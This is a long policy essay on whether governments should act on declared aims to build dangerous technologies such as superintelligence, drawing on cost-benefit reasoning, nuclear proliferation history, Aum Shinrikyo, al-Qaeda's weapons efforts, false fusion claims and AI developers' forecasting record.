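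This gives some support to a graduated response, but Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits the use of AI much better than the development of superintelligence. It takes the technology's improvement as given and covers only how widely to use it, whereas a superintelligence might do its harm in the laboratory. People in the model learn at the same rate however little they use the technology, though Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more or might increase the danger. Their example also caps the damage in a sector at five times its output, which would be terrible but far short of extinction.

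### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, American officials feared that a Pakistani scientist had offered nuclear expertise to al-Qaeda. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, briefed Vice President Dick Cheney. According to *The One Percent Doctrine*, a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney responded that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our ...". He added that the matter was not about analysis.

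Cheney was right that officials should take a 1 percent chance of nuclear terrorism very seriously, but treating it as a certainty is an error. With a loss of 1,000 and an even chance of timely evidence, a 1 percent danger justifies spending up to about 4 on early action. Treating the danger as certain raises the limit to about 402, a hundred times as much. This removes the probability, p, from the calculation and makes the cost of acting, C, nearly irrelevant, because almost any measure costs less than a catastrophe assumed to be certain.

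Treating unlikely reports as certain does more harm when a government does it repeatedly. Suppose a government receives a hundred such reports, each with a 1 percent chance of being true, and acting on each costs 50. If officials treat every report as certain, each action seems worthwhile because it costs 50 and prevents an expected loss of 800. But on average only one report is true, so the government spends 5,000 to prevent an expected loss of 800 and acts against ninety-nine targets that were not doing what the reports claimed.

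The doctrine also discourages investigation, because a government that responds the same way to a 1 percent report and a 99 percent report has no reason to find out which one it has. It would therefore forgo better evidence, which was the cheapest way to reduce the expected loss in the earlier example. The response may itself have a 1 percent chance of causing disaster. An attack on scientists in Pakistan, which already had nuclear weapons, might have started a war, and anyone who applied the doctrine consistently would have had to treat that war as certain too.

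### Precaution against both action and inaction

Strong versions of the precautionary principle require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein calls such a principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. His objection resembles the philosopher Neil Manson's point that the precaution may be dangerous too. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), Sunstein makes a similar complaint about security policy and war, and argues that governments should weigh costs against benefits.

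The strong precautionary principle would forbid both developing superintelligence and banning it, since either might lead to deaths. People who use the principle against only one of them have usually decided in advance which risks to count.

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's position that a lack of decisive evidence should not be a ground for refusing to regulate. That position is enough to reject a demand for proof of capability, but it doesn't help governments choose between a reporting rule and a ban.

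In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends his own, stronger rule for catastrophes, which is that governments should take precautions against the worst outcomes. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate that even an unlikely catastrophe can carry a large expected loss. Politicians delay precautions that have immediate costs but much later benefits. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability at all, so the expected loss can't be calculated.

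The first two reasons are compatible with the calculations above, since they describe mistakes officials make when doing them. The third departs from them by putting weight on the worst case when p is unknown. Sunstein's own objection applies to this approach unless one side's worst case is clearly worse than the other's. That is plausible for a ban within one country, because decades of lost progress would be bad but not as bad as extinction. It is much less clear for an air strike on data centres in a nuclear-armed state, where the worst case on either side might end civilisation.

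### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Comparing expected costs also has a weakness when L is enormous, because even a tiny probability can then justify action. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about the probability, but say it is generally agreed to be above zero, and they think that is enough because the possible harm is so great. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that even a small probability of existential catastrophe "could be highly practically significant".

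Bostrom's remark is true, but a probability "above zero" could be one in a trillion or one in ten. About 8 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all of them amounts to eight expected deaths. If a trillion people might otherwise live in the future, the same chance adds about a thousand expected lost lives. An advocate who counts enough future people can use any probability above zero to justify any sacrifice, so policy would depend on how large a disaster advocates could imagine.

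Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save trillions of people if you hand it over. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you give him any chance of telling the truth, he can raise the number of people he promises to save until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people would keep the wallet, but it is hard to explain why without giving up expected value as a way to make decisions.

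One reply is that a ban might also have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, perhaps by stopping work that would have prevented some other disaster. Without evidence that one of these chances is larger, officials have no reason to base the decision on either. Another reply is to limit how much a loss can count. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a model by Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing human extinction. In the model, whether people should use the AI depends heavily on how averse they are to risk and on whether the benefit they get from extra consumption has an upper limit. Officials could also ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but then someone could divide a large risk into many small ones and have all of them ignored.

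None of these replies is entirely satisfactory. They matter most for projects with almost no prospect of success, since a probability of one in a million is nearly always a guess. The leading advocates of a ban on superintelligence do not depend on such numbers, because they think the danger is at least several percent likely. At that level, a large but ordinary loss is enough to justify considerable sacrifice. If their estimate is far too high, appealing to future generations does not rescue the argument, because the same appeal would justify acting against any danger anyone could name.

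### How officials decide when they see numbers

American intelligence agencies have preferred to give officials estimates in words such as "likely" rather than in percentages. One of their reasons is that numbers imply more rigour than the evidence supports, and so might make an official too ready to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers of about colonel's rank, and on 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

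In the first experiment, participants read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Some saw probabilities in words and others saw equivalent percentages. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely", or 65 percent likely, that the hostages were in a particular compound in Syria. If they were there, it was "very likely", or 80 percent likely, that soldiers could bring them out alive. Participants then rated their support for the mission and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

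Percentages lowered the public's support for action by almost half a point on average. The results for officials were mixed. In the main group of 208, who saw all three proposals, support fell by only 0.1, which could easily be chance. In a second group of 199, who saw only the rescue proposal, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

Friedman and colleagues leave open why this happened. One possible reason is that people can multiply numbers. "Likely" followed by "very likely" sounds promising, but 65 percent of 80 percent is 52 percent, so the rescue's chance of success was only slightly better than even. The danger from a declared project is also a product of several probabilities, so it could be fairly low even if each of three steps is called "likely".

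More caution is not always better, because acting on incomplete information is sometimes right. The proposals were also all military, and in each, caution meant holding back. Someone deciding whether to ban a technology might see the ban as the cautious choice, so the experiment can't show how numbers would affect that person's decision.

In the second experiment, participants made their own estimates on thirty-five questions about foreign affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages scored 14 percent worse than those who chose from seven phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The difference came largely from the weakest estimators and disappeared among the better half of participants. Percentages therefore seem safer for people reading estimates than for people making them, at least without training.

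Brief training may be enough to reduce overconfidence. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 officials in over forty NATO members and partner countries. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 58 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain in every answer. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence. However, these were quick survey answers rather than finished intelligence reports, and an earlier study of about 1,500 Canadian intelligence forecasts found too little certainty.

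Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to false positives, which he thinks may help explain why governments exaggerate threats. An official's first guess at p may therefore be too high, which would make early action look better than it is. Friedman recommends that agencies require analysts to consider several hypotheses. For a declared project, analysts would estimate the chance that it fails as well as the chance that it succeeds.

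## How well stated aims predict what gets built

An analyst can estimate a declared project's chance of success by starting with the record of similar projects and adjusting for what is known about this one, including the announcement itself. The announcement should change the estimate less if many people with no such aim would have announced the same thing.

### When a statement is evidence

A statement is evidence of an aim only if people who have the aim are more likely to make it than people who don't. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and can't be held to it. A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for someone without the aim to copy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a government that mobilises troops in a crisis. Because mobilising is expensive, other countries can learn something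 from it about how far the government will go.

In the example from the case for waiting, an announcement raised the chance that an AI developer was serious from 10 percent to only about 11 percent. Among a thousand such developers, 90 serious ones and 720 others would make the announcement. If half of the serious announcers then spend billions of dollars on chips and staff, but only 2 percent of the others do, that leaves 45 serious developers and about 14 others. A developer that both makes the announcement and spends the money therefore has a 76 percent chance of being serious.

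This result depends heavily on the 2 percent figure. Chips are also useful for running chatbots, so perhaps 20 percent of the other announcers would buy them anyway, which would lower the probability to 24 percent. Officials learn most from spending that makes little sense for any other purpose, such as a uranium enrichment plant in a country with no reactors to fuel.

Announcing an aim can also harm whoever announces it. A start-up that announces a superintelligence may attract investors, but a state that announces a nuclear weapons programme invites sanctions and possibly bombs. North Korea's announcement in 2006 carried such risks. If half of the states that wanted a weapon announced a programme and only 1 percent of the rest did, an announcement would raise a 10 percent suspicion to about 85 percent. A public promise can also become damaging to break, which political scientists call tying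 hands. This applies slightly to an executive who promises superintelligence by a certain date, though investors seem to forgive missed dates.

Even costly signals go out of date. Patell and Guest point out that the standard models of costly signalling assume a state's aims are fixed, but leaders change their minds or lose office. A costly signal also reveals only what the sender wants or believes, not whether the technology is feasible, and people have spent fortunes on machines that could not work.

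### People who threaten and people who attack

Threat assessment, the study of people who might commit violence, deals with a similar problem. In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), the psychologist Robert Fein and the Secret Service agent Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked or nearly attacked prominent public figures between 1949 and 1996. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand. About two-thirds had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack, often to a relative or colleague or in a diary. Fein and Vossekuil therefore distinguished making a threat from posing one, and advised investigators to look for behaviour such as acquiring a weapon or following the target's movements.

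Their figures show how often attackers had made threats, not how often people who make threats go on to attack. Suppose that in a country of 330 million people, 10,000 people threaten officials and ten people attack officials, but only one of the attackers had made a threat. Only one in 10,000 people who made threats would have attacked, but that is still more than 3,000 times the rate among everyone else. The police would be right to look into the threats, but if they did nothing else they would miss nine of the ten attackers.

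Most serious AI developers will probably announce their aims, because they need investors and staff who believe in their plans. A state that wants a forbidden weapon will usually hide its aim, much as an assassin keeps quiet so that the target doesn't get more guards.

### States that sought nuclear weapons

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) is the best count of nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1930s. About 31 countries at least explored a programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. So about a third of the countries that explored the idea got the bomb, as did about 59 percent of those that launched a programme. Another published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17, which would raise the 59 percent to about 63 percent.

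These high rates don't measure how often stated aims succeed, because Bleek classified countries by what they did, and most of them announced nothing at the time. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes four ways in which states pursue the bomb, one of which is hiding. The start and end dates of nuclear programmes are also ambiguous, according to Montgomery and Sagan (2009) in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*. They complain that researchers rarely check whether other dates would change their findings, and that people are too quick to base policy on the results.

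The rates are also a poor guide to a technology that nobody has built. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, so the remaining uncertainty was whether a particular country could make one. Projects that began before then are a closer match for superintelligence. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all investigated the bomb during the war. Only the American project, with British help, produced one before the war ended, but five countries are too few to give a reliable rate.

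Outsiders' predictions about who would get the bomb have varied in accuracy. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or even 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, lists only two new countries that tested a weapon in the dozen years after Kennedy spoke, China in 1964 and India in 1974, though Israel is widely thought to have had weapons since the 1960s. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of declassified documents, found that American, British and West German intelligence agencies did not habitually inflate the risk when judging the nuclear intentions of India and Argentina during the Cold War, except when they expected an arms race.

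### Terrorists who wanted weapons of mass destruction

The main count of terrorist and insurgent events involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials is a University of Maryland database. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events between 1990 and mid-2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the materials are known to have killed at least one person in 65 of the attacks. The known deaths total 546, although the true number is probably higher.

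The database can't show what percentage of groups that declared their aims succeeded, because it counts events rather than groups and Binder does not report how many groups had announced their aims beforehand. It does show that people rarely get far with the more difficult weapons. Since 2011, all the attempted biological attacks in the database have involved only toxins, such as ricin. Binder concludes that the people involved generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. In a related database of individuals, all twelve people whose plots killed five or more had criminal rather than ideological motives.

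Al-Qaeda is the clearest case of a declared aim. Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and the following year his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri and the group's military chief started a chemical and biological programme. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* puts the programme's budget at $2,000 to $4,000. The group hired a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who visited Europe to look for a disease-causing strain of anthrax. He failed to get one, complained about money, and lost his position in 2000.

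His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and a laboratory in Kandahar. Anthrax is common among Afghan cattle, so he might have isolated a dangerous strain from an infected animal. But he would still have had to grow large quantities of spores, refine them and find a way to spread them, which has been difficult even for state programmes. Al-Qaeda abandoned the laboratory after the American invasion in October 2001.

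Al-Zawahiri wrote in 1999 that his group had become aware of these weapons only because "the enemy" kept expressing concern that they were easy to make. A government that publicises the danger of a weapon can therefore help give others the aim of building it.

Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, argues that American pressure, rather than incompetence, prevented an attack by al-Qaeda, which had the ambition and even the technical capability. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who thought it possible that American intelligence had kept al-Qaeda from getting a Pakistani nuclear weapon. She also reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan and that it tested as genuine in Cyprus. The 9/11 Commission, however, concluded that the uranium was bogus.

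Both explanations are partly right. Rauf failed before the invasion, though no outsider had stopped him. The invasion then ended Sufaat's work before it was clear whether he would have done better. Harmouch runs a consultancy that advises governments on such threats, which is a reason to check her more alarming claims but not to dismiss them. She also documents that al-Qaeda has kept the aim. In a book published in 2022, a late al-Qaeda deputy claimed that weapons of mass destruction would be within reach in a few years, and the group's current leader wrote in 2023 that having them was essential.

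Some specialists give such statements a lot of weight. RFE/RL's *Do we "get" Al-Qaeda and its goals?* reports that Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had led the CIA's work on terrorists and such weapons, was convinced after a year of studying what al-Qaeda's leaders had said that they were serious about getting a nuclear device. He was probably right about what they wanted, but more than 25 years after bin Laden's declaration, al-Qaeda has never carried out the kind of attack bin Laden had in mind. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, did kill people with sarin, but when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 it had only a harmless vaccine strain.

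### Projects missing from the counts

All these counts depend on which projects began, which ones continued and which ones anybody found out about. Government policy affects all three.

Some projects never start because governments deter them. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that American sanctions have seldom stopped a nuclear programme already under way, but since the late 1970s they have discouraged other countries from starting one. Countries that depended on the United States had too much to lose, so those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes that sanctions could hardly hurt. This made the sanctions look ineffective. Fearon (2002) describes a similar effect in military crises. A country that issues a challenge has usually already considered that its opponent may fight, so further threats tend to fail even when they are credible. By the same reasoning,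 developers who continue openly after a government has threatened to punish them are probably more determined than average.

Other projects start but do not finish because somebody stops them. Suppose that 20 out of 100 projects would succeed if left alone, and governments stop 15 of those 20. The recorded success rate will be 5 percent. If officials conclude that such projects are harmless and stop intervening, four times as many will succeed. Researchers paid little attention to interrupted terrorist plots until recently, which is why *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* examined them. Binder thinks failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. Binder also notes that plotters are known to have abandoned 32 plots themselves, and that at least 12 of these led to a plot with conventional weapons.

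Secrecy can hide successes as well as failures. South Africa built a small nuclear arsenal in the 1980s, dismantled it, and admitted this only in 1993. An analyst counting nuclear states in 1985 from public statements would have missed it. Some secret projects may also have failed so early that nobody recorded them, and including these would lower the success rate. Since the errors run in both directions, nobody can correct the published rates just by raising or lowering them. The rates are still a useful rough starting point if officials remember that governments were already trying to stop such projects.

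### The feared German bomb

Germany's wartime nuclear project was secret, so the Allies had to infer its aim. They had some reason for concern. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt pointing out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. According to the letter, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was attached to the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments.

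In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. The estimate was far too low, but it made a bomb look practical. They had no information that Germany was working on one. They reasoned that the necessary physics was public, that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon, and that the best defence was the threat of a similar one. They therefore wanted Britain to start work even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb.

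The Allies later learned that Germany was increasing production of heavy water, which some kinds of reactor use, at a plant in occupied Norway. But when Peierls went through German university lecture lists, he found that most of the physicists were still teaching their usual subjects in their usual places, which would have been odd if Germany had a crash programme.

The first American grant for uranium research was only $6,000. Much larger sums came after a British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and in late December 1942 Roosevelt approved the Manhattan Project's huge plants. So the American effort grew mainly in response to evidence about feasibility, while evidence about the German project stayed thin. The German army decided early in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the project, which continued as fairly modest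 research on reactors.

The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how close the Germans were to an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944 it captured von Weizsäcker's papers, which convinced the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. In April 1945 the team found an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, in southern Germany, that had never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

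The Allies were right that a bomb was feasible and that German officials were interested in 1939, but by late 1942 they were badly wrong about the German effort. Frisch and Peierls were reasonable to recommend a bomb given what they knew in 1940, since a German monopoly would have been disastrous. But building one did nothing to stop Germany from building its own, while sabotage and bombing of the Norwegian plant at least slowed the German reactor work. The American project also continued after its original purpose was gone. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the weapon against Japan. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) repeats the common account in which the American bomb led to a Soviet one, which then prompted Britain and France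 to build theirs.

### Announced breakthroughs that were false

On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that his scientists had produced controlled nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, had led the work on Huemul Island, in a Patagonian lake. Perón had given Richter an expensive laboratory and appears to have believed him. The spending was a costly signal that correctly showed Perón was serious, but he was wrong that Richter had achieved fusion.

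Foreign scientists were mostly scornful. No foreign government tried to stop the project, and several increased their own research. The American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer doubted Richter's claim, but it set him thinking about how to confine a hot gas with magnets. Within months the US Atomic Energy Commission was funding his design, the stellarator. In Moscow, where physicists had already proposed a magnetic reactor, the news from Argentina seems to have hurried the government into approving a fusion programme that May. Britain also expanded its work.

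Perón sent a group of Argentine scientists to the island in September 1952, about eighteen months after the announcement. Their inspection took only days. The instruments detected no radiation from nuclear reactions, and the physicist José Antonio Balseiro concluded that Richter's electric arc was far too cool for fusion. The government closed the project that autumn.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of false breakthroughs, and a list of known ones could not show how often announcements are true. Eminent scientists and elected legislatures have made these mistakes, as well as dictators and eccentrics. In January 1958 Sir John Cockcroft, a Nobel laureate who directed Britain's main atomic research centre, said he was 90 percent certain that its ZETA machine had achieved fusion. His colleagues withdrew the claim in May. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced fusion at room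 temperature, and within weeks the state's legislature had set aside $5 million for it. Later that year a federal panel found no convincing evidence for the chemists' claim.

Governments lost little in these cases because they responded with research. If the United States had bombed Huemul Island in 1951, it would have destroyed a laboratory that could not produce fusion, and many people might still believe Richter had succeeded. A claim that something already works is easier to check than an aim, because inspectors can ask for a demonstration.

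### What AI developers said they would build, and when

AI leaders have attached dates to many predictions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* report several of them. The AI Forecast Ledger, an unsigned website, grades some in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

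| Who and when | What they predicted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to the AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months | Missed by that date |
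| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Arguably met in mathematics; still open for the rest |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI research "intern" at OpenAI by September 2026 | Partly met, judging by OpenAI's 2026 figures |

The last row is the closest to a stated aim, because Altman was describing something his own company meant to build. TechRadar reported that in 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of short research tasks. Whether they qualify as interns depends on how much one expects an intern to be able to do.

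One of the five settled predictions in the ledger is recorded as a success, because an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Five is a small sample, and the site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions. It also scores a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true. That is fair to someone who relied on the date, but officials deciding whether to take an aim seriously need to distinguish the two.

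In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about advanced AI, compared eighteen months of AI forecasts with results. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it most.

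Todd gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of them by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July.

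Some forecasts of AI progress have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. These forecasters were looking less than a year ahead, when trends are easier to extend, so their success is compatible with Todd's finding that many longer-range forecasts were far too low.

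The leaders have done worse at predicting their technology's effects on society than at predicting the technology itself. Altman said in 2026 that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (Thubron, *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*). He had expected AI to eliminate far more entry-level office jobs by then. This is his own assessment, but it is plausible because a company controls what it builds much more than how employers use it. Officials should probably give more weight to a developer's forecast of its next model than to its forecast of the catastrophe or prosperity that will result.

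Eighteen months is a short record, and it covers only companies that survived. Earlier AI researchers were often wrong by decades. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Japan's government spent roughly $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on "fifth generation" computers that were supposed to reason. The project trained many engineers but fell well short of its goals.

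Unlike these, the recent predictions mostly extend a trend that outsiders can measure in systems that already work. This makes them more credible for the next year or two. They are less informative about superintelligence, which would have to go well beyond anything measured so far. Todd's rule of allowing up to three times as long as predicted has no track record for predictions that reach that far, and it would have failed badly for Simon's.

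But officials who ignore the companies' dates need some other estimate, and independent experts have not always provided a better one. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

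## Whether evidence of capability arrives in time

Officials can manage with poor forecasts if evidence of a dangerous capability is likely to appear early enough, and governments are likely to act on it quickly enough, to prevent harm. If evidence appeared in time in 90 percent of cases, but governments acted fast enough in only 60 percent of those, waiting would work 54 percent of the time. That is too low to justify waiting in the original cost example.

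### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is unusually well documented because several people who built its weapons later talked to researchers from prison. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used these interviews and letters to reconstruct the story in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security.

Aum grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in 1984. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he first predicted a catastrophe that spiritual practice could avert, later taught that only his followers would survive it, and finally taught that they should bring it about. Early in 1989 members strangled a follower who wanted to leave. That April Asahara preached that an enlightened person may kill someone who is building up bad karma, because the victim will have a better rebirth. In August the Tokyo government gave in to protests and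 legal threats and recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which brought tax advantages and some protection from official interference. In November members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. They left an Aum badge in the flat, but the police took sixteen days to visit the sect.

Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, ran for parliament in February 1990 and won 1,783 votes out of about half a million. He then told his inner circle to obtain botulinum toxin. Between March and July they tried 20 to 40 times to spread it at targets including parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the sect noticed the attempts. In October the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum expected a raid and destroyed the traces of its weapons work on the land, so the police never knew they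 had interrupted that work.

The biological programme resumed in 1992, this time with anthrax. In 1993, members released a harmless strain from a building in a Tokyo neighbourhood, and residents complained about the smell. According to Bleek, the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

Aum's chemical programme went better. In 1993 a young chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, made a small amount of the nerve agent sarin. He said he ordered his equipment openly through Aum's companies because he thought the sect only wanted to defend itself against a gas attack. His superiors then demanded 70 tonnes and built a factory near Mount Fuji. The United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents cost $30 million. The factory never produced any sarin, and all the sarin Aum used came from much smaller laboratories.

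On 27 June 1994, members of the sect released sarin in Matsumoto, aiming at judges they expected to rule against it. The judges survived, but the gas killed eight other people and injured hundreds. The local police concentrated their investigation on one of the victims, who kept weedkiller at home.

### Why the police waited

Takashi Kakimi ran the criminal affairs bureau of Japan's National Police Agency at the time. According to a Nippon.com review of his book, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, his bureau learned that summer that a judge hearing a case about Aum was among those hurt in Matsumoto. It also learned that a company linked to the sect had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, and that an Aum newsletter printed before the attack had mentioned sarin. On 16 November the agency's laboratory found sarin residue in soil from near the sect's base.

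Nine days later Kakimi's bureau had a plan to search Aum's premises, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025). On 15 December the heads of the agency discussed it for an hour and decided a search was premature.

The police delayed raiding Aum for several reasons. No Japanese law prohibited making poison gas, as Danzig and colleagues point out, so the police needed some other crime to justify a search. They were investigating two cases in which Aum had allegedly held people captive, but did not yet have enough evidence for arrests. Tokyo's police force had the necessary staff and equipment but no jurisdiction, because it had no Aum crime of its own to investigate. Officials also feared that officers would die in a raid on a sarin plant. The Kobe earthquake in January 1995 then caused further delay, the Los Angeles Times (1995)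 reported.

Some of these obstacles were weaker than they seemed. After the subway attack, the police arrested Aum members for offences as minor as running red lights and failing to return a library book, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). Japanese specialists told US Senate staff that years of official inaction had convinced the sect it was untouchable, according to a report republished by the Federation of American Scientists.

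The police had the Tokyo crime they needed on 28 February 1995, when Aum members abducted a notary's employee, who died in captivity. On 17 March senior officers effectively settled on a raid for 22 March. Aum knew that a raid was coming, and six of its followers served in the Tokyo police, so one of them may have passed on the date. "We didn't expect an attack," Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025), but on 20 March members released sarin on five subway trains. They killed at least 13 people, and the official count of the injured passed 6,000, though Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm.

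### When each rule would have triggered

| A rule that responds to | Sign | Date | Time before the Tokyo attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated aim of building chemical or biological weapons | None | Never | None |
| An inferred aim of mass violence | Sermon justifying killing; disappearance of the Sakamoto family | 1989 | More than five years |
| Somebody's capability | Sarin attack in Matsumoto | June 1994 | Nearly nine months |
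| Preparations by Aum | Police learn about the chemical purchases | August 1994 | More than seven months |
| Aum's capability | Sarin residue in the soil | November 1994 | Four months |

A rule based on stated aims would have missed Aum, because the sect never advertised its violent plans. A rule based on inferred aims could have flagged it in 1989, but many groups expect the end of the world and hardly any build weapons, so the rule would have produced a great many false alarms. The police didn't need such a rule, because they already had three disappearances and a sect badge to investigate. A proper murder investigation might have exposed the sect before it made any sarin.

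The evidence of capability came too late to save the people killed in Matsumoto, but it came four months before the Tokyo attack. That was enough time for a government with the necessary law, equipment and chain of command to act. Japan banned making and possessing sarin only after the Tokyo attack, according to the US Office of Justice Programs.

Even hesitant police work did some good. When a newspaper reported the soil results on 1 January 1995, Aum put a Buddha statue at the factory entrance and destroyed its weapons, including about 20 litres of sarin. The batch that members hurriedly made for the subway was roughly half as potent as the one used in Matsumoto. But the expected raid also prompted the attack, so a government that waits until a group is armed has to account for the risk that the threat of a raid will provoke the group to attack.

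Better intelligence on Aum might not have made the danger obvious. Zanders (2000), in *The Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, used the sect to show that people can be certain a programme exists without knowing what it can do. Danzig and colleagues imagine observers who each saw one part of the sect. Someone who knew only about its search for uranium in Australia would have thought the sect eccentric and basically harmless, while someone who saw only its chemical work would have called the sect formidable.

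### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union hid a much larger programme for much longer. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. At about the same time, its leaders approved a huge secret effort to develop new ones (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Soviet officials gave this work a higher secrecy classification than their nuclear programme because the treaty was about to make it illegal.

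The Soviet biological weapons programme faced no treaty inspections. Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention had included verification and a ban on weapons research, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, according to a presentation at the University of Maryland (2013). The programme also had a civilian cover organisation, Biopreparat. One of its laboratories, run by the chemist Vladimir Pasechnik, officially worked on vaccines and crop protection, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

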